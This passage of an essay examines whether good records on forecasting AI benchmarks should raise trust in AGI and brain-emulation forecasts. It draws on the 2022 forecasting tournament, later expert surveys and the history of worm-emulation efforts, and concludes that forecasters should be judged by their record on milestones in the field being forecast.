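The argument for trusting AGI forecasts from people with good benchmark records is that benchmark progress and AGI share some causes. A person who expected the Olympiad result probably understood that companies would spend heavily and that larger models would keep improving, and both beliefs also matter for forecasting AGI. On this view, people who underestimated benchmark progress should move their AGI dates earlier.

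80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* considers forecasts from the heads of AI companies, who were predicting AGI in two to five years. They have obvious reasons to exaggerate, but they see new systems before anyone else and have been among the most accurate forecasters of recent progress. The article predicts slower progress than they do, though perhaps by only a few years. This is a sensible way to treat a biased but well-informed source, but the size of the correction is a guess, because the companies' record covers short-range progress, not AGI.

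The main evidence against assuming that a good forecasting record carries over to AGI comes from the 2022 tournament, where the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on existential risks. This is useful evidence against using track records to choose between pessimists and optimists about the long-run future. However, the accuracy scores covered bioweapons and hydrogen as well as AI, and the long-range questions were about catastrophe, not dates for AGI. Comparing people's accuracy on AI questions with the dates they forecast for AGI might give a different result.

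*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* notes that superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on short-range questions about politics and economics, and that there is little evidence their skill extends to technical fields or distant dates. Their poor forecasts of AI benchmark results support that doubt.

Forecasters have treated the benchmark surprises as weak evidence about the long run. In 2025 and again in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same 264 experts and superforecasters how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where level 8 means a technology of the century, like electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These increases may be too small given how often the forecasters had been surprised, or the forecasters may be right that test scores are weak evidence of how far AI will change society.

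The next large test comes in 2030, the deadline for a question in the 2022 tournament on whether Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by a likelihood ratio of nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one (0.99/0.91).

### From benchmark records to uploading

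A good record of forecasting AI benchmarks is much weaker evidence of skill at forecasting brain emulation. AI can help with some of the work, as it already does in tracing neurons, so faster AI progress should bring emulation somewhat closer. But emulation also needs microscopes, living animals, preserved tissue and large budgets. In those respects it is more like capturing carbon dioxide from the air than like a programming test. The tournament's forecasters overestimated carbon capture by a factor of at least 30.

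Armstrong and Sotala were more hopeful about this kind of forecast. They distinguished progress that needs new insights, which is very hard to date, from progress that needs only sustained work and money. They thought brain emulation was one of the few routes to AI with a convincing case that hard work would be enough. If so, forecasters should be able to break it into measurable steps and predict it more accurately than they have predicted AGI. The missed dates for emulating a worm are discouraging, because researchers already had a map of the worm's neural connections and enough computing power.

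Readers deciding whose uploading forecasts to trust should therefore check how well each forecaster has predicted milestones in that field, such as the price of mapping a mouse neuron or the share of a brain that researchers can record at once. Someone who predicted those well for ten years would deserve more trust about uploading than someone who correctly predicted AI results on every mathematics benchmark.
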